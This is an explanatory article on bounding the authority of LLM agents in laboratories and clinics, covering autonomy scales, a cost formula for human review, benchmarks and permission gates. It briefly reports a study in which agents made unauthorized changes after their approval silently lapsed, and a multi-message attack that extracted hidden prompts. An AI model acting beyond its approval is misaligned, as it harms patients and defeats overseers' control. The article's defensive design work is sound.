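# Limiting what LLM agents may do in laboratories, literature databases and clinics

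## What do LLM agents do in biomedicine, and what does it mean to limit their authority?

An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that pursues a goal over several steps by calling software tools and reading the results. In biomedicine, such agents search the literature, analyze data, design experiments and answer patients' phone calls. A few send instructions to laboratory robots, and one in Utah renews prescriptions. Limiting an agent's authority means deciding which of these things it may do, how much of each and with whose permission, and then enforcing those limits.

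The word "agent" is used loosely. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted a system as an agent if it did at least one of four things: work in a loop, call outside tools, keep a memory between steps, or split its work among several modules. It excluded models that only answer a medical question. A system could meet this definition and still be unable to alter anything, so you can't judge how dangerous a hospital's "agent" is without knowing which tools it has.

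### The agent loop

The model starts with a goal and a plan. It writes a tool call, which is a structured request to outside software, such as a database search or a medication order. The software carries out the request and returns a result, which the model uses to choose the next step. This repeats until the model produces a final answer, somebody stops it, or it reaches a limit on time or steps.

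LLM agents can search the biomedical literature. For example, a biologist might ask an agent which genes make immune cells weaken during a long illness. The agent queries PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and gets several thousand records. It narrows the query, reads the most relevant abstracts and writes an answer with citations.

An instrument run follows the same pattern, with robots carrying out the experiments. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to work on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell parts instead of in living cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* explains that GPT-5 wrote the recipes, software checked that each one was valid and physically possible, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston ran the reactions. The model then used the results to design the next round.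 Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that the project ran more than 36,000 experiments, and cautions that the AI doesn't deserve all the credit. The cost of producing the protein fell by 40%, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*.

Suppose a hospital doctor asks an agent to correct a patient's low potassium. The agent queries the electronic health record (EHR), the software that stores patients' data and lets clinicians place orders, and finds that the potassium level is slightly below normal. It then checks the patient's kidney function, because failing kidneys can't clear extra potassium, and too much potassium can stop the heart. Finally, it submits an order for potassium chloride, reads the EHR's confirmation, and requests a repeat blood test for the morning.

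In all three cases the tool call itself is only text. Here is one for a research agent, adapted from Huang (2026), in *Agent-managed sandboxes for scientific workloads*:

`manageMachine(action='delete', machines=["worker-1", "worker-2"])`

The line requests the deletion of two temporary computers. They are deleted only if another program reads the line and carries it out, and that program can refuse. Such a program, which allows, refuses or holds a proposed action before it takes effect, is called a permission gate.

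### Reading, drafting and executing

In the potassium case, the agent reads when it looks up the blood test. It drafts if it writes an order that waits for the doctor's signature, and it executes if it sends the order straight to the pharmacy. Executing involves state-changing actions, which alter a record, an instrument, a sample or a patient's care.

The model has the same error rate whether it is allowed to read, draft or execute. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it gets one order in a hundred wrong and that doctors catch half of the bad drafts. Then one order in two hundred goes out wrong when the agent drafts, and one in a hundred when it executes. An agent that only reads places no orders, though it can still mislead a doctor with a wrong summary or pass private data to someone who shouldn't have it. Some actions are also irreversible. A doctor can reread a chart, but nobody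 can take back a swallowed dose or recover a tissue sample that a robot has used up.

The line between drafting and executing is not always clear. Sean McGunigal, director of AI at Epic, a large American maker of EHR software, gave the example of an agent that notices a patient is behind on vaccinations and sends the patient a message. That is executing, even if the stakes are small. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Epic is building AI agents into its EHR*, McGunigal says programmers wrote out each step for older software, while "we instead give an agent a purpose." This is convenient, but it makes limits important because nobody has listed in advance what the agent will do. A drafting agent also becomes an executing one if a doctor signs every draft without reading it.

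### From chemistry agents to Biomni

LLM agents could operate laboratory equipment by 2023. That year Coscientist, which a team at Carnegie Mellon University built around OpenAI's GPT-4, planned chemical reactions and ran them on automated hardware. ChemCrow, whose journal version appeared in 2024, gave the same model a set of chemistry tools and used a robotic platform to make an insect repellent. Biomni, from Stanford University, was designed for tasks across biomedicine. Its developers posted a preprint in June 2025 and published in *Science* in July 2026. By then more than 10,000 laboratories were using a prototype, according to Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026).

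To build the environment for their agent, Biomni, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model read 2,500 recent papers from 25 fields and extract the tools and databases that the work required. Human experts checked the tools. The finished environment had 150 specialized tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. When given a question, Biomni selects the relevant resources, writes a plan, writes and runs code for each step, and revises the plan as results arrive. The average number of steps ranged from 6 to 24, depending on the kind of task.

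Biomni can access a great deal of data but can do hardly anything in the physical world. In one test, it designed a procedure for inserting a gene-editing guide into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. A scientist then carried out the procedure exactly as written, and both bacterial colonies the scientist sequenced were correct. The developers call this a single demonstration and describe links to laboratory robots as preliminary. Physical experiments remain largely out of reach, according to epocrates' *Stanford open-source AI agent runs biomedical lab research* (2026), a synopsis of the *Science* paper.

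Even when an agent only analyzes data, someone needs to check its conclusions. From 458 files of wearable-sensor data on 30 people, Biomni concluded that body temperature rises after meals by 2.19°C on average, with individual values as high as 15.56°C. Huang and colleagues present this as a pattern that people would otherwise have missed in the raw data, but core temperature does not rise by 15°C after a meal. A slipped sensor or a warm room is a much more likely explanation for the highest values, and may also have inflated the average (the median was 1.10°C).

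### Instruction and enforcement

One way to keep an agent like Biomni out of a folder of patient records is to write in its prompt that it must not open the folder. This is an instruction, and it works only if the model interprets it correctly and gives it more weight than everything else in its input. Running the agent on a machine that doesn't contain the folder is enforcement, which works whatever the model does.

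Two versions of Biomni show the difference between asking an agent to respect other people's files and keeping those files out of its reach. The open-source release was frozen in April 2025, and snap-stanford's *Biomni* warns that it runs model-written code "with full system privileges". The agent can reach files, the network and system commands, so the developers advise isolating it in production. A prompt could ask this version to respect other people's files, but it wouldn't block access to them. Phylo, the company that now runs the hosted version, puts each session in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment where only the user's own folder is present, according to Phylo's *FAQ*.

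The risk in the open-source release arises because Biomni acts by writing code. Many other agents choose from a fixed list of functions, and whoever runs one can limit it by removing functions from the list. Huang and colleagues chose code because it can combine tools in ways that no one planned in advance. But code can do anything the machine permits, so whoever runs Biomni has to set the limits on the machine.

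Health records raise the same issue. Epic plans to let outside agents connect to its software in 2027 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI applications to data and tools. Deans (2026) reports in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* that the company has not specified which functions it will open to them. That choice will affect what agents can do more than the protocol will. If Epic opened lab results but no ordering function, an agent using that connection couldn't place an order, even without a rule against it. Brendan Keeler, a consultant on health-data exchange, pointed out that software that operates the screens as a human user would can sometimes reach more of a workflow. That appeals to developers, but it also offers a way around the limited connection, since a screen-operating agent can presumably do whatever its login allows.

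The usual principle for granting access is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. Biorouter, a research agent at the University of California, San Francisco, partly follows this principle. UCSF's *Getting started* explains that the user picks one working folder for each chat and can see any other folders the chat may use, each with a "Revoke" option.

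Enforcement covers only what somebody thought to write down. Ginkgo's software could reject a recipe that the robots couldn't mix, but that check doesn't show that an experiment is worth running. A sandbox protects what lies outside it. Phylo lets its agent create and delete sandboxes as it works, and they all share one workspace, so a mistake in one can still spoil files that another needs.

### Approval, delegation and bounds

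Case-by-case approval means that a person authorizes each action before the agent carries it out. This is the strict sense of "human in the loop", a phrase that people also use for much weaker arrangements. A Biomni user, for instance, can review the plan, watch each step and intervene at any time, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* (2026). That is useful, but the agent continues without approval unless the user intervenes. Strict approval would be tedious with Biomni because each task takes 6 to 24 steps, so a scientist who asked ten questions in a day might face more than a hundred requests.

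Delegated authority is permission that a person gives once for a class of actions, within stated limits, instead of approving each case. The agent's scope is the set of actions, records, amounts and times that the permission covers. For example, a hospital might let an agent order oral potassium, up to a fixed daily dose, for adults on one ward with normal kidney function, until the end of the month. The agent refers cases outside its scope to a person, which is called escalation. Utah's prescription pilot is an attempt at delegation in medicine, and several proposed scales of clinical autonomy are meant to help identify which actions are suitable for it.

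An agent has bounded authority if it can act only within a scope set by people, whether or not anyone approves each case. An agent whose scope is written only in its prompt has delegated authority but not bounded authority, because it can still act outside that scope. Approval doesn't guarantee bounds either. If a doctor signs off on every order but the agent's login lets it place orders unsigned, the approval step is also only an instruction. Someone has to build human oversight, which Ardic (2026), in a review of clinical agents, describes as a safeguard for deployment rather than one of an agent's intrinsic capabilities.

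### What is in use in late 2026

Many of the AI tools that hospitals have deployed read, summarize or hold conversations. In August, Ochsner Health in Louisiana began using Ergo Visit, an Epic tool that summarizes a patient's record and guides the clinician through an outpatient appointment (Hughes, 2026, *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*). MUSC Health in South Carolina has extended "Emily", a voice agent linked to its Epic records, to its pharmacies (Pennic, 2026, *MUSC Health Expands Epic-Integrated AI Agent “Emily” to Retail and Specialty Pharmacy*). Duke Cancer Institute is bringing a voice agent to the nurse triage line at all eight of its sites, after a pilot in which the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*). That figure doesn't measure whether the calls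 that needed a nurse still reached one quickly, which is what matters for a cancer patient with a fever.

Epic is moving toward agents that act. In October it launched Connectors, which lets its agents perform tasks in other companies' applications as well as read from them (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). The same month, the company was exploring agents for routine visits as a way to reduce appointment delays, according to *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026). The agents for routine visits don't yet have a track record on which a hospital could base a purchase.

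In laboratories, most agents only write protocols or analyze data, and people largely control the experiments, according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence agents for biological research*. James Zou, who builds such agents at Stanford, went further in July 2026, telling Armitage (2026), in *Agentic AI in biomedical research*, that agents "can't work in the physical world yet". The Ginkgo experiments show that this is too strong, though it fairly describes any laboratory without robots for an agent to instruct. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* reports that automation has spread unevenly and that genomics is among the fields most ready for it.

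Evidence from patient care lags behind the launches of healthcare agents. Xu and colleagues found that research on these agents consisted mostly of benchmarks and controlled tests. Ardic, writing in November 2026, found relatively few prospective studies of agents in routine care.

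## Which actions should wait for a human's approval?

A doctor can't approve every tool call, so hospitals have to decide which actions should wait for approval. To decide, they need to describe how much authority the agent has over each action and compare the harm a review prevents with the work and delay it adds.

### Five levels of autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a scale from A0, where software only informs, to A4, where it manages care and adapts as it goes. The table gives an example of each level, none of them from the paper.

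| Level | Name | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Present information | Summarize a patient's chart before a visit |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend an action that a clinician then carries out | Rank the blood thinners that would suit a patient with an irregular heartbeat |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action that takes effect once a clinician approves it | Fill in a potassium order for a doctor to sign |
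| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Carry out a class of actions within set limits, with no approval of each case | Renew a blood-pressure prescription that meets a written protocol |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manage care over time and adjust its own approach | Run a patient's warfarin treatment for months, changing both the dose and the testing schedule |

Liu and Liu's scale assigns levels to task-action pairs rather than products. Each pair is a task and an action considered together, within the workflow where the agent operates. The blood thinner warfarin shows why. Too high a dose causes bleeding, and too low a dose fails to prevent clots. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that reads each new blood test of a patient on warfarin, looks for causes of an abnormal value, such as a missed dose, and alerts staff.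 It can't change the dose without human consent.

The levels apply to this agent's individual actions rather than to the agent as a whole. Displaying the trend in the blood tests is A0, suggesting a lower dose is A1, and preparing the new prescription for a doctor to approve is A2. The clinic might later let the agent make small dose changes from a fixed table on its own. Those changes would be A3, while its other actions would stay at their current levels.

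The workflow matters because two hospitals could set up the same software differently. The same potassium order would be A2 where doctors sign it and A3 where they don't, so a vendor can't truthfully sell "an A2 agent". Ahn (2026) similarly argues in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* for grading autonomy by the actions an agent is allowed to take.

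Liu and Liu's scale is one of several. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* has one more level and states what kind of supervision each level requires. An older scale, which *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* attributes to Sheridan, has ten. At Sheridan's level 5, the machine carries out its preferred action if the user approves. At level 6, the user has a set time to veto it. Liu and Liu's definitions would probably put the veto at A3, because the action goes ahead if the user doesn't respond in time.

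It isn't yet clear whether different people would assign the same action to the same level. Liu and Liu call for independent tests of this and of whether using the scale improves care.

### What changes when an agent can act

Liu and Liu call the step from A1 to A2 the action-enablement boundary. At A1, a doctor who reads a recommendation for potassium still has to open the order form, choose the drug and type the dose. At A2, the order is already filled in, which can save a lot of work. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, warn that tools can increase clinicians' workload if clinicians must still interpret the output and carry out each step by hand.

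A doctor who types an order by hand has a much better chance of noticing a wrong dose than one who clicks "approve". Liu and Liu therefore require the authorization at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor who can see the proposed dose but not the kidney test it depends on cannot give informed approval.

The step from A2 to A3 is the delegation boundary. From A3 on, nobody has to authorize each case before the agent acts. Someone may still check the action afterwards, but by then the patient may have taken the drug. Hospitals already delegate to people this way. For example, nurses often give flu vaccines under a standing order, without asking a doctor about each patient.

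Utah is considering a similar boundary in law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language that would let a "directive" system carry out a clinical action before a provider reviews it, provided the system follows an approved written protocol. Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a licensed clinician has assessed "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives it. Approving forty refills with one click would seem to fail that test, so a clinic that did this would in practice be running at A3.

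Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional and say that level A1 or A2 may remain the right choice. The American Medical Association holds that evidence must justify giving agents clinical authority, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA*.

A hospital can also set different levels for different patients. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting AI act alone on some cases and assist clinicians with the rest. A clinic could delegate refills to the agent for patients with normal, recent kidney tests and have a doctor approve the others. It could also move an action back down the scale when conditions change, a control that Liu and Liu recommend. For instance, if the connection to the laboratory failed, the agent could no longer check whose kidney tests were normal, so all refills would go back to a doctor.

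### What makes an action worth holding

Whether an action should wait for approval depends on how much harm a mistake would do and, separately, on whether anyone can undo that harm. A week on the wrong blood-pressure tablet usually does little damage, and the doctor can switch the patient back. If an agent mistakenly tells a patient that she has cancer, a second message can correct the error but can't undo the fright it gave her.

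In the companion paper *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) make recovery from failure a condition for giving AI the authority to take physical action, such as repositioning a patient in bed. They ask whether staff would detect a failure, could interrupt it and could reverse or treat the harm, and whether the consequences have a limit. If the answers are bad, the hospital should restrict the action, redesign the system or refuse permission. Competence is necessary but doesn't make up for a failure from which the patient can't recover.

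How soon someone would notice a mistake also matters for office work. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, part of a guide to AI governance for academic medical centers, discusses an agent that handles prior authorization, which means getting an insurer to agree to pay for a treatment. The agent interprets the patient's data, compares it with the insurer's criteria and submits the result on the hospital's behalf. Any mistake reaches another organization's system before anyone at the hospital looks at it. The guide treats the delay between an action and its discovery as the relevant safety variable. By that standard, a form that nobody will read for three weeks may need approval more than a clinical order that a pharmacist will check within the hour.

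Time pressure is usually a reason not to wait. Thongprayoon and colleagues point out that decisions about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, are particularly time-sensitive. If an agent notices at 3 a.m. that a patient with failing kidneys is due for ibuprofen, which can make the injury worse, a nurse may give the drug before a doctor responds to the agent. The hospital could let the agent postpone the dose and notify the doctor, since a nurse can still give the ibuprofen an hour later, but it shouldn't let the agent start dialysis just because time is short.

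The last consideration is how often the agent is wrong. Vendors will want to talk about this one, but a hospital can't use an error rate without a way to weigh it against the other considerations.

### When review pays

Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, and L the average loss if a wrong action goes ahead. Let s be the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of each review, including the delay. Without review, the expected loss per action is p × L. With review, the errors that the reviewer misses still cost p × (1 − s) × L, and the hospital pays c every time, whether or not the action was wrong. Review is cheaper when

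p × (1 − s) × L + c < p × L,

which simplifies to

**p × s × L > c.**

A review is worthwhile if the loss it prevents on average exceeds its cost. For illustration, suppose an agent proposes prescription refills and 3% of them are wrong. If a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones, a wrong refill costs $5,000 on average, and a review costs $10, then each review prevents an expected loss of 0.03 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $90, well above its cost.

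Now suppose the agent sends appointment messages, with the same error rate, reviewer and review cost, but a wrong message costs only $20. Each review prevents 36 cents of loss and still costs $10. A clinic that reviewed 200 of these messages a day would spend $2,000 to prevent $72 of loss. It would do better to send them unreviewed and fix the mistakes when patients call.

With these values of p, s and c, review pays when a mistake costs more than about $556. For the refills, review would stop paying if the agent's error rate improved ninefold, to below one in 300. A clinic would need a lot of data to confirm that improvement.

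The considerations in the previous section all affect the formula. Severe and irreversible harms raise L, and a good chance of early discovery lowers it. The $5,000, for example, might be the average loss when one wrong refill in ten leads to a $50,000 hospital stay and a pharmacist or the patient notices the other nine. Time pressure raises c, sometimes by far more than the doctor's time is worth. The 60% is only a guess, and the share of errors that reviewers catch has to be measured separately.

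The calculation should also allow s to fall as the agent improves, because reviewers who rarely see an error may stop looking for one, which is a form of automation bias. If p fell from 3% to 0.5%, an attentive reviewer would still prevent $15 of loss per refill review. If s also fell to 30%, each review would prevent only $7.50 of loss, less than the review would cost.

Even when the formula favors review, the action may be a bad one to automate, because the formula only compares using the agent with and without review. It leaves out the option of not using the agent. In the refill example, errors that the reviewer misses still cost $60 per refill, so the total with review is $70. Suppose that doctors who write refills themselves get 1% wrong, at an expected loss of $50 per refill. Then the agent is worth using only if it saves more than $20 of a doctor's time on each refill.

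### Where the rule fails

The rule works best for common mistakes with moderate costs and badly for rare catastrophes, because nobody knows the probability p of a catastrophe well enough. If an agent makes no dangerous error in 1,000 test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. If such an error would cost $10 million and a reviewer catches 60% of errors, a review could be worth anything from nothing to $18,000, depending on which error rate in that range you assume.

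The rule also treats each action's risk of error as independent, but an agent's mistakes often share a cause. If a software update makes the agent misread a unit of measurement, it may get every affected order wrong that morning. Reviewing the first few orders could prevent the remaining errors, so the formula greatly underestimates the value of those reviews.

Liu and Liu's condition for physical actions avoids this problem because it doesn't let a low error rate offset the risk of an unrecoverable failure. It is probably the better approach for the most dangerous actions, in software as well as in robotics. It would be a poor rule for all actions, though, because almost any clinical action could have a terrible outcome in some patient. A sensible policy would require approval for a short list of actions, whatever the estimate of p, and use the formula for the rest.

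Reviewers also reject actions that were correct. Let f be the share of correct actions that a reviewer blocks, and B the loss from blocking one. Review then pays only if

p × s × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B.

Suppose wrongly blocking a refill leaves a patient without blood-pressure medicine for a while, at an average cost of $1,000. If reviewers block 2% of correct refills, this adds about $19 to the cost of each review, and review is still worthwhile. If they block 10%, it adds $97, and the clinic would do better without review. Counting only the errors that reviewers catch therefore overstates the value of strict reviewers.

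Some harms have no agreed dollar value. An agent might reveal a patient's HIV status to a relative, or patients might lose trust in a clinic when they learn that no doctor saw their prescriptions. You can assign these harms a value, but whether an action should wait for approval will then depend mostly on the value you picked.

Even when everyone agrees on the costs, they fall on different people. The clinic pays $10 for each review, while the patient bears most of the $5,000 loss from a wrong refill. A clinic that counted only its own losses, say $300 per wrong refill, would drop the review because it would save the clinic only $5.40 on average, less than the $10 it costs. The calculation is a guide to what the clinic should do only if L includes the harm to patients.

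### How often agents get it wrong

An agent's error rate depends on its tools as well as its model. In an early demonstration, Goodell and colleagues tested language models on clinical calculations, such as scores that estimate a patient's risk. Ahn reports that agents based on LLaMA, Meta's family of models, gave wrong answers 88% of the time, and agents based on OpenAI's GPT did so 64% of the time. With calculators built for the specific tasks, the error rates fell to 16% and 4.8%. This worked better than letting the models look up the formulas or write their own code.

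These models are old, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to current models. The comparison still shows that a hospital may be able to reduce errors more by supplying a validated calculator than by adding a reviewer. The reviewer in the refill example would cut the GPT agents' error rate only from 64% to about 26%. But an error rate of 4.8% is still well above the one in 300 at which the hypothetical clinic could stop reviewing refills.

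An agent that only calculates something has not yet acted. In 2025 a Stanford team released MedAgentBench, which tests agents in a simulated electronic health record system. The system contains realistic profiles of 100 patients, with more than 700,000 data elements, and agents use the same kind of software interface as in commercial systems. Two internal-medicine physicians wrote the benchmark's 300 tasks, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks. In a typical task, the agent looks up a lab value, checks how recent it is and orders a new test if necessary. Other tasks ask the agent to work out a dose of potassium or to send a patient advice about a wound. The agent has eight rounds to finish each task.

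The best model in the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the tasks. It therefore failed about 30% of them, ten times the 3% rate in the refill example, and the tasks were fairly simple. A second version of the benchmark added 300 multi-step tasks to test whether agents could handle unfamiliar workflows. Another successor, *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), tests only whether agents can answer questions from records. Agents struggled with the records' structure even when they had retrieved the right information, and an agent that misreads a record may then place a wrong order.

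*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) set harder tasks, adapted from 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Each agent was given the patient's record and tools to search it, prescribe drugs, order tests and make referrals. A task took 27 tool calls on average. The researchers divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints, and for many of these a program inspected the record afterwards to see whether the agent had actually placed the right order. An agent completed a task only if it passed every checkpoint in it.

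OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of tasks on a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with 31.7%, and the best open-source model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 18.7%. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier. Stronger ones have come out since, so today's best agents probably do better.

GPT-5.5 attempted every task three times and succeeded all three times on 28% of them. If every task had been equally hard, a model with a 46% success rate would have done that on only about 10%. The agent therefore completes some tasks dependably and others hardly ever. This is encouraging for proposals like the one from Jia and colleagues, because a hospital could try to find the dependable tasks and delegate only those. But three runs are far too few to establish that a task is safe to delegate.

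An agent can fail a task without doing anything dangerous. With 6.7 checkpoints per task, an agent could complete 46% of tasks while passing about 89% of checkpoints, if its failures were independent. They probably cluster, which would make the true checkpoint pass rate lower. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion and more often left out a detail, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. In an earlier study of 20 fictional cancer cases, which Ahn also describes, 9% of an agent's responses were not clinically correct, but only 6 of 245 were potentially harmful. p depends a great deal on what you count as wrong, and L has to match that definition.

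An approval step would also miss some of the failures in PhysicianBench, because the agent never placed an order for anyone to review. When agents failed to carry out an action, they had usually written the correct action in the patient's note without ordering it. The next doctor may read in the note that the patient is getting a CT scan and assume that someone has arranged it. To catch this, the hospital would have to compare the agent's notes with the orders it placed after the agent finishes.

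Agents also seem to be worse at choosing treatments than at making diagnoses. Apart from GPT-5.5, no model in PhysicianBench completed more than 23.5% of the treatment-planning tasks, while the best of these models completed 43.6% of the diagnosis tasks. In the simulated hospital stays of *ClinEnv* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), models had to commit to drugs and procedures in stages, and they identified the discharge diagnosis far more reliably than they chose the right treatment. A good diagnosis score is therefore not a good reason to let an agent place orders without a human's approval.

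Most of these tests leave out difficulties that arise in real clinics. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) tested models with doctors who left part of a request unstated and patients who described things ambiguously, and found that even the strongest models were "far from reliable". Most tests of clinical agents also involve one patient at a time and no time pressure, as *Asclepius* (2026) points out, so they provide little evidence about urgent overnight cases, in which waiting for approval is most harmful. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather, 2026) argues that benchmarks should also measure whether the agent worked safely and used resources well. For example, an agent might prescribe the right drug after ordering five scans that the patient didn't need.

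EHR software can also be an obstacle for agents. PhysicianBench gives them structured data, whereas an agent that operates the EHR's screens has to find the right tab, read scanned reports and remember to sign an order instead of leaving it as a draft. HealthRex's *SimEHR* simulates those screens and comes with a recording of Claude Opus 5.5 working through a demonstration task. HealthRex plans a version of PhysicianBench for SimEHR. Until that version has scores, it isn't safe to assume that an agent's results on structured data will carry over to the screens.

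A hospital can get a more relevant number from its own records by running an agent at A2 for a few months and measuring the share of proposed refills that reviewers correctly reject or change. That share is p × s, the only information about the agent and the reviewer that the formula requires. If reviewers correct 1.8% of refills and a wrong one costs $5,000, each review prevents $90 of loss on average, even if nobody knows p. A low rate may mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewers have stopped reading, so the hospital should have someone carefully recheck a sample of the approved refills before it drops the review.

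## How does software stop an agent from taking a forbidden action?

Suppose a hospital has decided that a doctor must approve every potassium order its agent writes. That decision has no effect unless a permission gate can hold an order back, and the easiest way to see what the gate has to do is to follow one order through it. The agent has found a potassium level of 3.3, slightly below normal, and writes this tool call (the function is invented, and mEq stands for milliequivalents, the usual American unit for potassium):

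`orderMedication(patient="4471", drug="potassium chloride", dose=40, unit="mEq", route="oral")`

The gate checks that the agent may use this function and has filled in its fields properly. It then checks whose credentials the order carries and what they cover, and applies the hospital's rules about the drug, the dose and the patient. If the order needs approval, the gate checks that a doctor has approved this exact order and that the approval is still valid. The order reaches the EHR only after passing these checks. If a check fails, the gate refuses the order or holds it for a person to review.

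### Outside the model

The hospital could instead write all of these checks into the agent's prompt. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested how well that works for agents doing jobs such as updating a support ticket. The prompt told five models that they could make a change only while their approval, and the conditions behind it, still held. In 36 runs per model, the approval or one of the conditions changed partway through and nothing alerted the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol then made an unauthorized change in 25 of these runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. When the agents were told that this had happened, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorized change in 1 run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, still did so in 10.

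The two stronger models mostly followed the rule when they knew the facts. But in 22 of the 36 silent runs, the agent couldn't have found the change with its tools. A gate can look up the approval when the order arrives, so it doesn't depend on what the model has read.

Some designs rely partly on the model to stop forbidden actions. Pylarinou, Gortzis and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring*, propose agents that hand a case to a clinician when their stated confidence falls below 0.75. An agent that is confident about a wrong dose would pass that test. The researchers also propose comparing doses with a reference table and always escalating certain actions, such as changes to a surgical plan. These safeguards are closer to a gate, because they don't depend on the model's confidence.

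The gate also has to hold the credentials, because an agent with the EHR password could send the order directly and skip every check. If only the gate has the password, a mistaken or manipulated model can still propose a bad order but can't place it directly. Anything in a prompt can also leak. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an attack spread over several messages raised the average success rate at extracting hidden prompts from 17.7% to 86.2% across ten models. The paper advises keeping passwords and access keys out of prompts.

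In the medical-device gateway described in *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026), the model stays outside the trusted part of the system, and fixed logic determines which data it can reach, what it may propose and what effects a proposal can have. The tests used synthetic data and no physical device, so they support the design's feasibility but provide little evidence about its safety on a ward.

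### Tools and parameters

The simplest limit is an allow-list, a fixed list of the functions an agent may use. In PhysicianBench, Liu and colleagues gave agents separate tools for reading records and for creating medication orders, test orders, appointments and messages. A hospital with similar tools could allow test orders but not medication orders.

An allow-list of tool names is often too coarse, so the gate has to check the parameters as well. The PhysicianBench tool that orders tests also makes referrals, so an agent with permission to order a blood test could also refer the patient to a surgeon. Santos-Grueiro found a published security advisory about this kind of gap in OpenClaw, an agent product that could run an allow-listed command with different arguments.

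Parameter validation means checking that each field is present, has the right type and contains a permitted value. For the potassium order, the gate would confirm that the patient exists, the dose is a positive number and the route is one the hospital uses for this drug.

Units need particular care. If the agent ordered 40 mg of potassium chloride instead of 40 mEq, the order would still look well formed, because milligrams are a valid unit for most drugs. But 40 mEq weighs about 3,000 mg, so the patient would get just over 1% of the intended dose. Somebody should therefore write a rule for this drug that makes the gate accept only milliequivalents.

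### Identity and scope

Next, the gate needs permission from the EHR to place the order. Hospitals can grant this permission through SMART on FHIR. FHIR is a standard format for exchanging health data, and SMART is a set of rules for giving software access to it. HL7 maintains both, and its specification *SMART App Launch* covers programs that run without a user present. The hospital registers the program in advance and decides what the program may access. When the program needs access, it proves its identity with a signed message and receives a token, a string of characters that it attaches to each request.

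Each token carries scopes, which are short codes for what its holder may do. For example, `system/Observation.rs` lets a program read and search the observations, including blood tests, that the hospital has authorized it to see. The letters c, r, u, d and s stand for create, read, update, delete and search. The potassium agent's gate would need that scope and `system/MedicationRequest.c`, which permits creating medication orders, but it wouldn't need permission to delete anything.

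The scope `user/*.cruds` is much broader. According to HL7, it permits reading and writing every resource the current user can access. An agent with this scope and a doctor's login could do nearly anything the doctor can do in the EHR. Role-based permissions avoid this by tying the agent's access to a job, such as "potassium agent", instead of to a person's account.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* reports that many commercial tools request broad access during setup because it simplifies integration. It advises hospitals to negotiate for least privilege, the minimum access that lets the tool work. For instance, an agent that drafts insurance requests has to read a patient's list of diagnoses but doesn't need to write to the medication list.

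Tokens for these unattended programs should last no more than five minutes, and the EHR must check on every request that the token hasn't expired and that its scope covers the request. The short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but it does little to limit the agent, which can keep requesting new ones. To cut off an agent, the hospital has to withdraw its registration, and even then a token already issued could still work for a few minutes. The *US Core Implementation Guide* requires servers to support token introspection, which lets software check whether a token is still active and could shorten that gap.

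An agent may also need records from several hospitals. The Argonaut Project's *SMART Permission Tickets* (2026) is a draft standard for signed permissions, called tickets, that a program can present to different record holders. Each holder exchanges the ticket for a local token, so nobody has to repeat the whole authorization at every hospital. However, an overly broad ticket could give the program too much access at several hospitals at once.

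Even well-chosen SMART scopes aren't enough to stop the potassium order, because permission to create medication orders covers potassium and morphine alike and sets no maximum dose. The gate needs its own rules for individual drugs and doses.

### Rules about the patient

A rule for potassium might block an order if the patient's last potassium result was normal or high, if that result is more than a day old, or if the patient's kidneys are failing. The gate should fetch these results itself instead of relying on the numbers in the agent's message.

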